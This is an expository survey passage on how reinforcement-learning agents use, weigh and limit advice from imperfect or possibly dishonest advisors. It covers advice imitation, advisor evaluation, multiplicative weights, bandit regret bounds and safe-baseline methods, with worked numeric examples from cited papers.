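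Q-change is the only one of these rules based on results, and it did worse than the other two. A single update is a noisy test, and useful actions don't always bring immediate reward. Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that Q-change performed badly in a simulated rescue task, where clearing rubble brings no reward until somebody heals the victim behind it.

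### Imitating the advisor

An exact memory of past advice, like a visit count, is of little use to a robot that sees through a camera. The learner in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a second neural network to predict the advisor's action from the image. Training minimises the sum of −log G(a | s) over the stored advice, where G(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the advised action a in state s.

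The network produces an answer for any image, even one unlike any the advisor commented on. The learner therefore runs it 100 times on the same image, switching off a random part of the network each time, and uses the prediction only if the answers vary little. It does this in half of all episodes, and only on steps where it would otherwise have moved at random.

In the 2021 experiments on three Atari games, the learner received 10,000 pieces of advice at the start of 3 million steps and turned them into between 67,000 and 105,000 imitated suggestions. In Pong, its final score was 13.4, compared with 6.7 when it used each piece of advice once and −2.8 without advice. The gains in final score were small in Freeway and Enduro, though the learner learned Enduro much faster. Imitation also introduced errors, with the imitated suggestions matching what the advisor would have recommended 85% of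 the time in Freeway, 68% in Pong and 54% in Enduro. The learner could tolerate these errors because each wrong suggestion replaced a random move, which was often wrong as well.

İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, let imitation override the learner's own choices too. The share of episodes with reuse fell from 50% to 10% between steps 500,000 and 2 million, and total reuse rose about tenfold. The program also set its own limit on how much the answers could vary, and asked for advice only where the imitation network was unsure. The table gives final scores after 5 million steps with 25,000 pieces of advice, averaged over three runs.

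| Game | No advice | Advice used once | Earlier imitation method | New method | Advisor's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,066 | 1,131 | 1,128 | 1,184 | 1,556 |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 28.8 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 12 |
| Qbert | 3,155 | 2,278 | 2,435 | 3,814 | 3,705 |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 6,538 | 8,054 | 8,614 | 8,178 |

In Qbert, the learner did worse with a short burst of good advice than with none, and did better only when it reused advice for a long time. İlhan and colleagues found that the longer reuse schedule helped more than their other changes, but they had no method for choosing the best schedule. All five advisors were competent, so these results don't show what would happen if a learner imitated a poor advisor for a long time.

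### Deciding where else advice applies

Imitation relies on a network to generalize advice to similar states. Persistent advising, a family of methods that Bignold and colleagues helped develop, instead stores the advice and reuses it in matching states. The learner follows a stored action with a probability that starts at 80% and falls over time. The simplest version requires an exact state match. A broader version groups states into a few clusters and applies each piece of advice to the whole cluster.

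The clusters can be very coarse. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers, and the standard procedure for choosing the number of clusters gave two. The paper replaces clusters with an encoder, a network that turns the last 16 states into a short list of numbers. The learner retrieves the five most similar stored cases above a similarity threshold. It takes a majority vote on the action, or an average if actions are continuous quantities such as forces, and rejects the result if the five disagree too much. The table shows how often each method reused advice.

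| How the learner matches states | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant with its speed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Encoder (one of two designs) | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |

Cart-Pole and Inverted Pendulum are both pole-balancing tasks. The encoder sped up early learning in all four tasks, although some of this gain may come from the extra records of the advisor's behaviour used to train it. Later in training, inappropriate averaged advice could lower the learner's reward in Inverted Pendulum. In Ant, a looser similarity threshold improved early performance but kept the learner from settling on a good policy. The encoder also remained sensitive to errors when the advisor's accuracy fell from 100% to 90%, because it checks whether a situation is familiar, not whether the advice was good.

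By explaining its advice, the advisor can itself specify which states the advice applies to. Guo and colleagues first convert a trained advisor's network into a decision tree, which leads to an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. With each action, the advisor sends the answers that led to it, such as "stairs on the left, no wall on the right". The learner adds this path to its own copy of the tree at the last question they share, and can then reuse the action in any state with the same answers. The learner relies on the tree less as training goes on.

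Guo and colleagues compared explained advice with plain advice in 2022, using budgets of 10 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, 300 in simulated soccer and 100,000 in the rescue task. Explained advice brought learners to the advisor's level much faster in Pac-Man and the rescue task, but helped only slightly in soccer. In the rescue task with 14 rooms, learners took about 6,000 episodes with explained advice and nearly 12,000 with an advisor that learned when to give advice, though the researchers could run the slower method only once.

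Explanations also helped the learner decide when to refuse advice. In another test, the advisor had trained in a building without rubble, and the learner's building had some. The learner ignored advice whenever the state involved rubble, because the advisor's explanations never mentioned it. It reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes, which neither learning from scratch nor retraining the advisor's network did consistently. This check catches advice from a different kind of building, but it would not catch wrong advice about rubble from an advisor whose explanations mention it.

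Golivand and colleagues found a similar benefit from stating when advice applies. In a simplified version of the submarine game Seaquest, an expert could answer five questions. Telling the agent to go up in one particular state covers only that state, whereas "go up when oxygen is low" covers every state where oxygen is low. Agents that received only actions averaged 40 points after 300,000 steps, and those that also received the conditions averaged 110. The ladder rule also had a condition, "when you are on a ladder", and because it was so broad, the inflated value spread to every rung.

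### When to stop relying on stored advice

If a learner uses each message ten times instead of once, the balance between the effects of good and bad advice changes, because the learner improves between uses. The result therefore depends on more than the advisor's accuracy.

When the robot is again just left of the charger, in the top row of the grid, "right" is worth 10, "down" and "left" are worth 7.91, and "up", which leaves the robot in place against the wall, is worth 8.9. A beginner choosing at random gets 8.68 on average. Advice to go right raises that by 1.32 and advice to go down lowers it by 0.77, so even an advisor that says "right" only 40% of the time and "down" otherwise is worth following. Once the robot has learned to go right by itself, it gains nothing from correct advice and loses 2.09 by following wrong advice, so following an advisor that is right 95% of the time makes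 it do slightly worse on average.

This is why many of these methods reduce reuse over time, and why the Mario learners that kept repeating advice started well but finished behind. Reducing reuse on a schedule limits how long bad advice can last, but it discards good advice just as quickly because the schedule doesn't depend on how well the advice worked.

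## Working with advisors who are honest but sometimes wrong

Fading out all advice on the same schedule makes sense only if the designer doesn't know how good the advisor is. A well-intentioned advisor may still be mediocre at the task, or may have learned a different one. A learner that could measure how good its advisor is could set how much it relies on the advice, and for how long.

### When advice leaves the learner worse off

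Even fairly good advice can cause negative transfer, which leaves a learner worse off than it would have been alone. Suppose an advisor knows a route to the charger that takes 30 moves, while the shortest takes 10. If the reward is +10 for arriving and −0.1 for every other move, the advisor's route earns 7.1 per episode and the shortest earns 9.1. A robot learning alone wanders for 100 episodes, averaging 4.1, and then finds the shortest route. A robot that always obeys the advisor earns 7.1 in every episode.

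| Episodes | Total when obeying | Total when learning alone | Reward lost by obeying | Reward lost by learning alone | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 710 | 410 | 200 | 500 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 1,775 | 1,775 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 7,100 | 8,600 | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |

The losses, called regret, are measured against taking the shortest route every time. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, say negative transfer occurs when ρ, the ratio in the last column, is above 1 at the time of measurement. By this definition, the same advice is helpful at episode 100 and harmful at episode 1,000. A fixed, imperfect advisor loses the same amount in every episode, while a learner that eventually masters the task stops losing, so ρ passes 1 for any such advisor given enough time.

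Zhan and colleagues also derive a condition for negative transfer from advisors that learned a different task. It simplifies to whether the learner's own policy would earn more reward on the new task than the advisor's policy would. For example, an advisor that earns 9 in its old building and 6 in the new one harms a learner that would reach 7 alone, but helps one that would reach only 5, so the advisor's score in its old building isn't enough to predict whether its advice will help. Checking the condition requires training a learner without advice and running the advisor's policy in the new building, which Zhan and colleagues say is usually resource-intensive.

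### Voting, then relying on the vote less

One algorithm asks every advisor for an action the first time the learner reaches a state, and stores the majority choice. If three advisors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three learned from the same outdated floor plan, they make the same mistakes, and the vote is no more reliable than a single advisor.

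In each round of training, the learner follows the stored votes with probability β and its own policy otherwise. It then uses all the data so far to estimate how the task works and plans a new policy from that estimate. In the experiments, β halved every round, from 50% in the first to about 0.1% in the tenth.

Zhan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the learner's total regret. It equals the limit for the same planning method without advice, multiplied by

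1 − β + ρβ

With β at 0.5, the factor is 0.5 for a perfect advisor (ρ = 0) and 2 for one with ρ = 3. This matches the intuition that good advisors help and bad ones hurt, but the theorem gives little information about how much. The formula uses the smallest β from any round, so under the halving schedule even a perfect advisor lowers the limit by only 0.1%. A higher limit also allows a greater loss but does not prove that one occurs.

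The 2016 experiments used ten advisors in three small tasks, including an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms. The learner matched the best policy when the advisors were optimal. When they chose actions at random or always recommended the worst one, the learner did worse than one without advice but could still reach optimal behaviour. An earlier method that only chose among the advisors' policies did not improve when the advisors were very poor.

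### Testing an advisor before relying on it

*Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to choose the starting point of a fading schedule for tasks in which several agents learn at once, as partners or opponents. At each step, the learner takes the advisor's action with one probability, a random action with another, and its own best action the rest of the time. The first probability, which is the learner's reliance on the advisor, falls linearly to zero or nearly zero. The learner's Q-values cover combinations of its own action and the other agents' actions, because the value of a move depends on what the others do.

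The Q-values provably converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The proof assumes restrictive conditions on the game. It assumes nothing about the advisor, which could even be adversarial, because the learner has stopped using advice by the time the result applies. The proof does not establish how long the learner takes to recover from bad advice.

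To set the initial reliance, the agents can first spend a separate phase evaluating the advisor. They learn Q-values with an update that replaces the best next action with the one the advisor recommends, so the values estimate what following the advisor would earn. They act on the advice about half the time during this phase. The total reward they collect, C, then gives the initial reliance:

(C − C_random) / (C_max − C_random)

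Here C_random is the total with an advisor that suggests random moves, and C_max is the highest possible total, reduced to allow for random exploration. An advisor no better than random gets a reliance of zero.

The 2021 experiments used Pommerman, a game in which players move around a grid and lay bombs to eliminate each other. A win scores 1 point, and a loss or draw scores -1. The table shows the evaluation of four advisors against an opponent that learned without advice. C_max was 90,000, and the researchers rounded the reliance up.

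| Advisor | What it can teach | Total in evaluation | Result of the formula | Initial reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All parts of the game | 63,000 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Avoiding danger and collecting power-ups | 34,000 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Collecting power-ups | −16,400 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Nothing (random moves) | −54,000 | 0 | 0 |

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues then trained learners with each advisor at several levels of initial reliance. Training lasted 100,000 games, and the advice stopped after game 50,000. The levels from the evaluation gave the best results or close to the best. More reliance on Advisor 1 improved results, but with Advisor 2 a reliance of 0.9 was no better than 0.7. Learners with Advisor 3 did clearly better than learners with no advice, though relying on it more helped little.

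Advisor 4 made the learner lose its early games. When the learner relied lightly on the advice, it recovered as the advice faded, and its total score overtook the opponent's. When it relied heavily on the advice, it showed signs of recovery but still trailed in total score after 300,000 games. Because the total includes every early defeat, a learner can trail while winning most of its current games. These scores compare the learner with its opponent, not with an unadvised learner. Recovery took even longer in a two-against-two version of the game, where a good advisor also helped more.

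Evaluating advisors can take more games than the training it is meant to improve. In another of the Pommerman experiments, evaluation took 100,000 games per advisor, and the training that followed took 50,000. The researchers treat evaluation as optional and suggest running it in simulation where possible.

Stopping early would take fewer games but could mean rejecting a good advisor. One advisor, which adapted to its opponent, played almost at random for about 5,000 games while it gathered information. It started out behind an advisor with fixed rules but ended well ahead.

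### Choosing among several advisors

A single number for how much to rely on advisors is too crude when one advisor knows how to escape bombs and another knows where to find power-ups. An earlier method for a single learner (Li et al., 2019) kept one table rating the advisors in each state and another rating the actions. An advisor's rating was the value of taking its suggested move and then following the learner's own policy. Early in training that policy is poor, so an advisor that suggests the first move of an excellent ten-step route gets a low rating if the learner can't complete the route.

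In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues instead rate each advisor by the reward the learner would get if it kept following that advisor. This is still an approximation, because the learner may switch advisors at the next step.

The learner chooses between conflicting suggestions with a weighted vote. An action's score is the highest rating among the advisors that recommend it, plus the sum of the ratings of the other advisors that recommend it divided by the number of visits to the state. Suppose one advisor, rated 6, recommends "left", and two others, rated 4 and 3, recommend "right". On the first visit, "right" wins by 7 to 6. On the tenth, "right" scores only 4 + 3/10 = 4.3, so "left" wins. The learner therefore follows the majority early on, while the ratings are unreliable, and the best-rated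 advisor later.

When ratings are negative, as they can be in a game where most players lose at first, the formula can favor one advisor's action over an action backed by two better-rated advisors. If the lone advisor is rated −6 and the two who recommend "right" are rated −4 and −3, "right" scores −7 on the first visit and loses.

The method, MA-TLQL, also reduces its reliance on advisors to zero during training. The 2023 study tested it and a variant in seven experiments, each with four advisors, and averaged the results over 30 runs. In two-player Pommerman, it beat the other learning methods whether the advisors differed in overall quality or each knew a different skill. When the advisors together could not teach everything needed to win, it significantly outperformed the best of them, so it must have learned the rest from the game. When they could, its lead over the best advisor could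 have been due to chance.

In the two-against-two game, MA-TLQL beat the other learning methods and the average advisor but not the best advisor. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues say it fell short because the task was harder and needed more than the 50,000 training games. Someone who knew which advisor was best would have won more by playing its moves directly.

When each change was added separately to the older method, the new way of rating advisors helped most. Voting helped less when the advisors had different skills, because they seldom agreed.

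A learner can also do better than any one advisor by moving to a state where another advisor does well. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) uses this idea as its standard of comparison. It values each state by what the best advisor would earn from there, and the learner looks for moves that lead to high-value states. Suppose following advisor A from the robot's current square would earn 5 and following B would earn 4. One square to the left, B would earn 9, but B would never go left from here. A learner that picks the better advisor and stays with it gets 5, while one that looks a move ahead goes left, follows B, and gets about 9. To estimate these values, the learner acts for a random number of steps and then lets one advisor finish the episode. This would be harmful, or even dangerous, if a poor advisor had control of a real robot.

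### Advisors that check whether their knowledge still applies

An expert from another task has a different problem, since some of its advice is excellent and some is useless. Campbell and colleagues let the advisor sort one from the other. The advisor keeps two estimates of how much future reward it would earn from each state. One is the estimate it learned in the old task, and the other begins as a copy and then changes with the rewards the learner receives in the new task. The advisor speaks only if

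| new estimate − old estimate | ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold that the designer sets. It first stays silent for a set period, so that the second estimate has time to change. After that, the chance of advice also falls over time, because a move that works as well as it used to may not be the best one available.

In one 2023 experiment, the advisor had learned to cross four connected rooms, and the learner faced the same rooms with a locked door. The advisor knew nothing about keys, so it advised walking straight to the door. The check blocked this advice until the learner had picked up the key and opened the door, then let the advisor guide it to the goal. Learners whose advice was filtered this way earned 66% more reward than learners without advice, compared with 48% more for learners whose unfiltered advice faded over time. Learners given constant unfiltered advice did not learn a useful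 policy.

The researchers also trained an advisor on the Atari game Air Raid and tested it on ten other games. The table shows the change in average reward after 10 million steps, relative to learning without help.

| Method | Games improved | Worst game | Median | Best game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered advice | 9 of 10 | −10% | +4.6% | +99% |
| Unfiltered advice that fades | 7 of 10 | −48% | +5.4% | +93% |
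| Copying the whole network and training it further | 3 of 10 | −90% | −3.0% | +73% |

Filtering reduced the worst losses but did not raise the typical gain. The results are slightly biased in its favour, because Campbell and colleagues tried up to three thresholds and reported the best. In the game Centipede, setting the threshold too high made performance drop sharply as soon as advice began.

The check compares outcomes rather than actions, so it can reject correct advice or accept outdated advice. If the new task doubled every reward, the estimate for a square would rise from 8 to 16, and the advisor would withhold advice that was still correct. If a new shortcut made another move worth 9.5 while the old route was still worth 8, the advisor would keep recommending the old route.

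### Advice that comes with a degree of doubt

Adding a probability to a recommended action doesn't fully express how unsure the advisor is. A 50% chance that a move is good could mean that the advisor has seen it succeed half the time, or that the advisor has no idea. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with subjective logic, a system in which an opinion about a statement has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability of the statement when nobody knows anything about it. The overall probability is

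P = b + a × u

In the example, a vehicle crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. It has four possible moves, so the base rate for a move being good is 0.25. An advisor who is certain that a move leads into a hole gives it b = 0, d = 1 and u = 0, so P is 0. With b = 0.6 and u = 0.4, P is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. With complete uncertainty, P is 0.25, which adds nothing to what the learner already assumed. An advisor who knows from experience that a move works a quarter of the time also gives a P of 0.25, but with no uncertainty, so the learner has reason to give that opinion more weight.

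Most people would struggle to supply these numbers, so Dagenais and David calculate some of them. They derive the base rate from the structure of the task and the uncertainty from the advisor's distance to the square in question, assuming that people know their own surroundings best. The program then combines the opinion with the learner's policy. In 2024 they reported that both human and simulated advisors improved the learner's rewards and exploration, even when the advice was uncertain.

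*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) applies the method to software engineering, where a learner searches for a long sequence of changes to a design model, for example to repair it. The advisor only has to score a state, such as −2 for a hole and +2 for the goal. Uncertain advice again improved learning substantially. Dagenais and David argue that an early guess can be more useful than a firm answer that comes late, because the learner makes its worst decisions at the start.

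An advisor's stated uncertainty protects the learner only if the advisor is unsure about the advice that is wrong. Someone standing next to a hole hidden under snow would give wrong advice confidently, and the distance rule would give that advice more weight because the advisor is close to the hole.

The learner can instead form its own opinion of each advisor. Dagenais and David describe a 2022 system by a different Guo and colleagues that combines feedback from several human trainers. The learner uses subjective logic to represent how far it trusts each trainer, and updates this trust after using the trainer's feedback. Under a standard rule in subjective logic, r correct answers and w wrong ones give a belief of r / (r + w + 2) and an uncertainty of 2 / (r + w + 2). Trust is belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, a trainer with 3 right and 1 wrong gets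 a trust of 67% and an uncertainty of 33%. A trainer with 30 right and 10 wrong has the same success rate, but the extra observations raise trust to 74% and reduce uncertainty to 5%.

A learner with many trainers also needs a way to decide which answers were correct. If it judges trainers by how often they agree with the majority, it will lower its rating of the one trainer who noticed that the charger had moved.

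### Mistakes that the reward does not reveal

Most of these methods depend on the reward to expose bad advice. If the robot's reward includes no penalty for crossing the forbidden carpet, an advisor that always takes that route will earn a high rating, and the robot will keep crossing the carpet after the advice stops. Late rewards also make bad advice harder to detect. A Pommerman game can last 800 steps and gives its only reward at the end, so one bad suggestion has little effect on an advisor's rating.

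A single reliance figure also hides rare mistakes. An advisor that gives excellent advice everywhere except at the top of the stairs could get an initial reliance of 0.9, and the learner would then follow the bad advice there nine times out of ten.

The methods also work best if the advisor doesn't change its behaviour in response to the learner. The theory behind MA-TLQL assumes fixed advisors, and evaluating an advisor before training is useful only if it behaves the same way afterwards. An honest advisor that is still learning may improve after the evaluation, and the learner would then rely on it too little. A dishonest advisor could give perfect advice until the learner has decided how much to rely on it, and then start misleading the learner.

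## Limiting the damage from advice of unknown quality

A learner that keeps testing its advisors is less exposed to one that turns dishonest after an initial test. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory, takes this approach. Its guarantees require no assumptions about the advisors' goals, and they hold even if an adversary that knows the learner's method chooses every outcome. But they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as its best advisor.

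### Cutting an advisor's weight after each mistake

In each round, every advisor makes a recommendation and the learner follows one of them. The learner then sees what each recommendation would have cost, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard method, known as multiplicative weights, gives every advisor a trust weight and follows each one with a probability proportional to its weight. After the round, it updates all the weights:

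new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The learning rate η sets how much a mistake reduces an advisor's weight. Suppose three advisors, A, B and C, each start with a weight of 1, and η is 0.69, so a loss of 1 halves an advisor's weight.

| Round | Chance of following A, B, C | Who is wrong | Learner's expected loss | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | B and C | 0.67 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
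| 2 | 50%, 25%, 25% | C | 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | 57%, 29%, 14% | A and C | 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 |

The learner's expected loss over the three rounds is 1.63. A and B, the best advisors, each have a loss of 1, so the learner's regret is 0.63. C has been wrong every time, and the chance that the learner follows it in the fourth round has fallen to 11%.

Over a long run, the learner should change the weights more gently. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives the usual choice for N advisors and T rounds, η = √(8 ln N / T), which is 0.043 for 10 advisors and 10,000 rounds. With a well-chosen rate, as Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022) explain in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, the regret is at most

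√((T/2) ln N)

For 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 107 with 10 advisors and 186 with 1,000. Adding 990 liars to a group of ten raises the limit by 79 mistakes, or fewer than one per hundred rounds. If the original ten include a good advisor, the learner will still do well.

The rule also limits the damage from an advisor that earns trust in order to abuse it. Suppose a liar gives perfect advice for 1,000 rounds and then lies in every round, while an honest advisor is wrong 10% of the time throughout. With η set for two advisors and 10,000 rounds, the liar's good advice saves the learner about 74 mistakes compared with always following the honest advisor. The lies then cause about 104 extra mistakes before the liar's weight becomes negligible. The net harm is about 30 mistakes rather than 104 because the liar had to give good advice to gain influence.

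When there are only two advisors, the learner can do somewhat better than multiplicative weights. Greenstreet and colleagues give an algorithm with a regret of at most √(T/2π) + 1.3. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is 41, compared with 59 for multiplicative weights. No method can do much better over a long run.

### When the learner sees only what it tried

A robot that turns right doesn't find out what would have happened if it had turned left. The usual algorithm for this case is EXP4, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002. It adds up the weights of the advisors that recommend each action and uses the totals as the probabilities of taking those actions. After acting, it has to estimate the loss from each advisor's recommendation. *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) describes this estimate, which is the observed loss divided by the probability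 of the chosen action for advisors that recommended it, and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the robot goes left with a probability of 5%, and going left always gives a loss of 1. When the robot goes left, the advisors that recommended it get an estimated loss of 20. The rest of the time, they get 0. The estimates correctly average 1, but they are very noisy, so EXP4 needs more rounds to tell the advisors apart.

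According to *Explore no more* (2015), the best known limit on EXP4's expected regret has a leading constant of √2, which makes it √(2KT ln N) for K actions, T rounds and N advisors. With four actions and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 429 for 10 advisors and 743 for 1,000. Both figures are four times the limits for a learner that sees the outcome of every action in each round.

No algorithm can avoid most of this extra regret. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the best possible regret grows as √(KT ln(N/K)), matching an upper bound Kale found in 2014. Their proof divides the advisors into about K/2 groups, each of which covers its own pair of actions. All the advisors choose at random, but one is right slightly more than half the time. Trying an action from one group reveals nothing about the others,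 so the learner has to search the groups one by one.

### How a small regret can hide a large loss

Regret compares the learner with its best advisor, so it can be small even when every advisor is terrible. If the best of ten advisors is wrong in 9,000 of 10,000 rounds, the limit allows the learner up to 9,107 mistakes. The learner could add its own policy as an eleventh advisor, which would raise the limit by only about 2. However, the learner's policy changes with practice, and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) assumes that advisors fix their recommendations in advance. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (2017) studies advisors that learn only from the rounds in which they are chosen. It describes a case where, however the learner chooses between them, its average regret per round may not shrink toward zero. In one version of that case, the regret is at least 0.038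 per round, or about 380 over 10,000 rounds.

Scoring losses from 0 to 1 can also hide rare disasters. If a fall down the stairs counts as a loss of 1 and a wasted step as a loss of 0.01, an advisor can build up its weight by saving steps and then cause a fall. A regret limit of 107 allows 107 more falls than the best advisor would have caused.

The guarantee means even less when the learner's actions affect what happens later. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two robots meet repeatedly in a narrow corridor, and each can push ahead or give way. Each earns 3 points if both give way and 1 if both push. If only one pushes, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. One robot is the learner, and the other copies what the learner did at their previous meeting.

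An advisor that always recommends giving way would earn the learner 3 points per meeting. Multiplicative weights, however, scores each recommendation against the move the other robot actually made. Pushing always scores higher, by 5 to 3 if the other robot gave way and by 1 to 0 if it pushed, so the learner ends up pushing every time and earning 1 point per meeting. Over 10,000 meetings, it earns nearly 20,000 fewer points than it would have by always giving way. Its regret is still small, because pushing was the best reply to each move the other robot made.

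De Farias and Megiddo solve this by following the chosen advisor for several meetings in a row, for longer each time it is chosen, and judging it only by the reward it actually earned. Giving way then averages close to 3 points, and pushing averages close to 1. In the long run, the method does as well as the best advisor would have done alone, provided the effects of earlier moves fade.

Sometimes the effects of an early move never fade. Suppose a robot's first move takes it through one of two one-way doors. Every later move loses one point in the left room and none in the right room. A robot that chooses at random loses about 5,000 points on average over 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because once it is in a room, it loses the same number of points whichever advisor it follows. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses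 an example of this kind and proposes measuring "policy regret" instead, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had made the alternative choices from the start.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if the environment can react to the learner's entire history. If the environment reacts only to the last few moves, the learner can repeat each action for a while and treat the average result as the result of a single round. With a fixed set of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 464 instead of 100 for 10,000 rounds.

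The same problem arises when advisors react to the learner. If a good advisor gives up after the learner has ignored it a few times, ordinary regret compares the learner with the poor advice that followed, not with the good advice it would have received had it listened. An advisor may also misreport its beliefs so that the learner gives it more weight, as the next section discusses.

### Trying out complete policies

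In reinforcement learning, nearly every move affects which states come next. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013) therefore follow one advisor for a long stretch, much as de Farias and Megiddo did. Their algorithm, RLPA, receives a complete policy from each advisor. It scores each policy by the average reward earned so far plus a margin for uncertainty, which is wider for policies it has tried less. It then runs the policy with the highest score until it has doubled the number of steps spent on that policy.

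RLPA drops a policy if its rewards fall too far below the estimate. From time to time, RLPA starts a new trial, twice as long as the last, and readmits all the policies. This lets it retry any good policy it dropped because the margin was too narrow.

For m policies, the regret grows roughly as √(Tm), regardless of the number of states. The proof requires that the best policy earns the same long-run average reward from any starting state. This rules out environments where an irreversible transition would lower that average.

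In the 2013 tests, the learner received four policies for moving around a grid, one of which was optimal. Over 100,000 steps, RLPA's loss per step hardly changed as the grid grew, while the loss of a standard algorithm without advice rose significantly. Another algorithm, which received four complete models of the grid instead of four policies, did better than RLPA on small grids but worse on large ones.

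The proved limit on RLPA's regret is much weaker than these results. With four policies and 95% confidence, it exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first 50 million steps. Azar and colleagues note that their margins are often too cautious.

RLPA also never learns to outperform its advisors. If the best possible policy earns 0.9 points per step and the best policy an advisor supplies earns 0.7, the learner loses another 20,000 points over 100,000 steps. Regret measured against the best advisor does not include this loss.

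### Using predicted Q-values without relying on them

A learner can surpass its advisors only if it uses advice as a starting point for its own learning. In *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2021) consider a learner that receives a predicted Q-value for every state and action before it begins, perhaps from a simulator or an earlier task. They wanted an algorithm that learns faster if the predictions are good and still learns if they are worthless. They measure regret against the best possible policy, so this benchmark doesn't depend on having a good advisor.

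They explain the main ideas with the simpler case of a single state, where the learner only has to find the best of several actions. Even very accurate predictions can be useless here. Suppose 99 actions are worth 0.9 and one is worth 1, and the predictions give 0.9 for all of them. The predictions are right for 99 actions out of 100, but they don't show which action is best.

Golowich and Moitra therefore define a condition called distillation, which in its basic form requires the predicted value of the best action to be at least its true value. Predictions that meet this condition can still be misleading about other actions. The "fooling set" contains the inferior actions whose predicted values are at least as high as the best action's true value.

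The learner keeps a range of plausible values for every action, based on its own experience. If a prediction falls outside the range, the learner replaces it with the nearest end of the range. It then takes the action with the highest adjusted value. Suppose the best action is worth 0.8 and has a prediction of 0.85, while another action is worth 0.5. If the prediction for the second action is 0.9, that action is in the fooling set, and the learner will try it until experience brings its adjusted value down. If the prediction is 0.7, the action is not in the fooling set, and the learner never has to try it, because the best action's adjusted value stays at 0.8 or higher as long as the ranges are correct.

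If the prediction for the best action is too low, however, the learner could settle on the second-best action and never find out. To prevent this, it begins by exploring as if it had no predictions, for a fraction λ of all rounds. For A actions, T rounds and G actions in the fooling set, the limits on regret, without constants and logarithms, are

√(GT) + √(λAT) if the predictions meet the distillation condition, and

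√(AT/λ) for any predictions at all.

With 100 actions, a million rounds and three misleading actions, the limits are as follows. Without predictions, the limit would be 10,000.

| λ | Limit with good predictions | Limit with arbitrary predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8,800 | 14,100 |
| 0.1 | 4,900 | 31,600 |
| 0.01 | 2,700 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 316,000 |

Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the limit by 2,200 if the predictions are good and raises it by 68,400 if they are bad. Reducing λ below about 0.01 gains the learner little more, because most of the remaining regret comes from testing the three misleading actions.

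A similar trade-off applies in full reinforcement learning. If the predictions are good, the size of the fooling set largely replaces the total number of state-action pairs in the limits. A robot with 60 Q-values and three misleading predictions would learn almost as if it had three values to find. But errors can compound from one step to the next, and the limits include large factors for the length of an episode. For ten-step episodes, the limit with arbitrary predictions includes a factor of 100,000. Golowich and Moitra did not try to reduce these factors, so their theorems are a better guide to the form of the trade-off than to how much a real robot would lose.

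### Staying close to a safe policy

In research on algorithms with predictions, "consistency" means how well an algorithm does when its predictions are right, and "robustness" means how well it does when they are arbitrarily wrong. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studies both for a system that has an untrusted advisor and a safe baseline policy whose performance is never far below the best possible. Its method, PROP, takes the action closest to the advice that is within a certain distance of the baseline's action. If the baseline would steer 10 degrees left, the advisor recommends 40 degrees left, and the permitted distance is 15 degrees, the system steers 25 degrees left.

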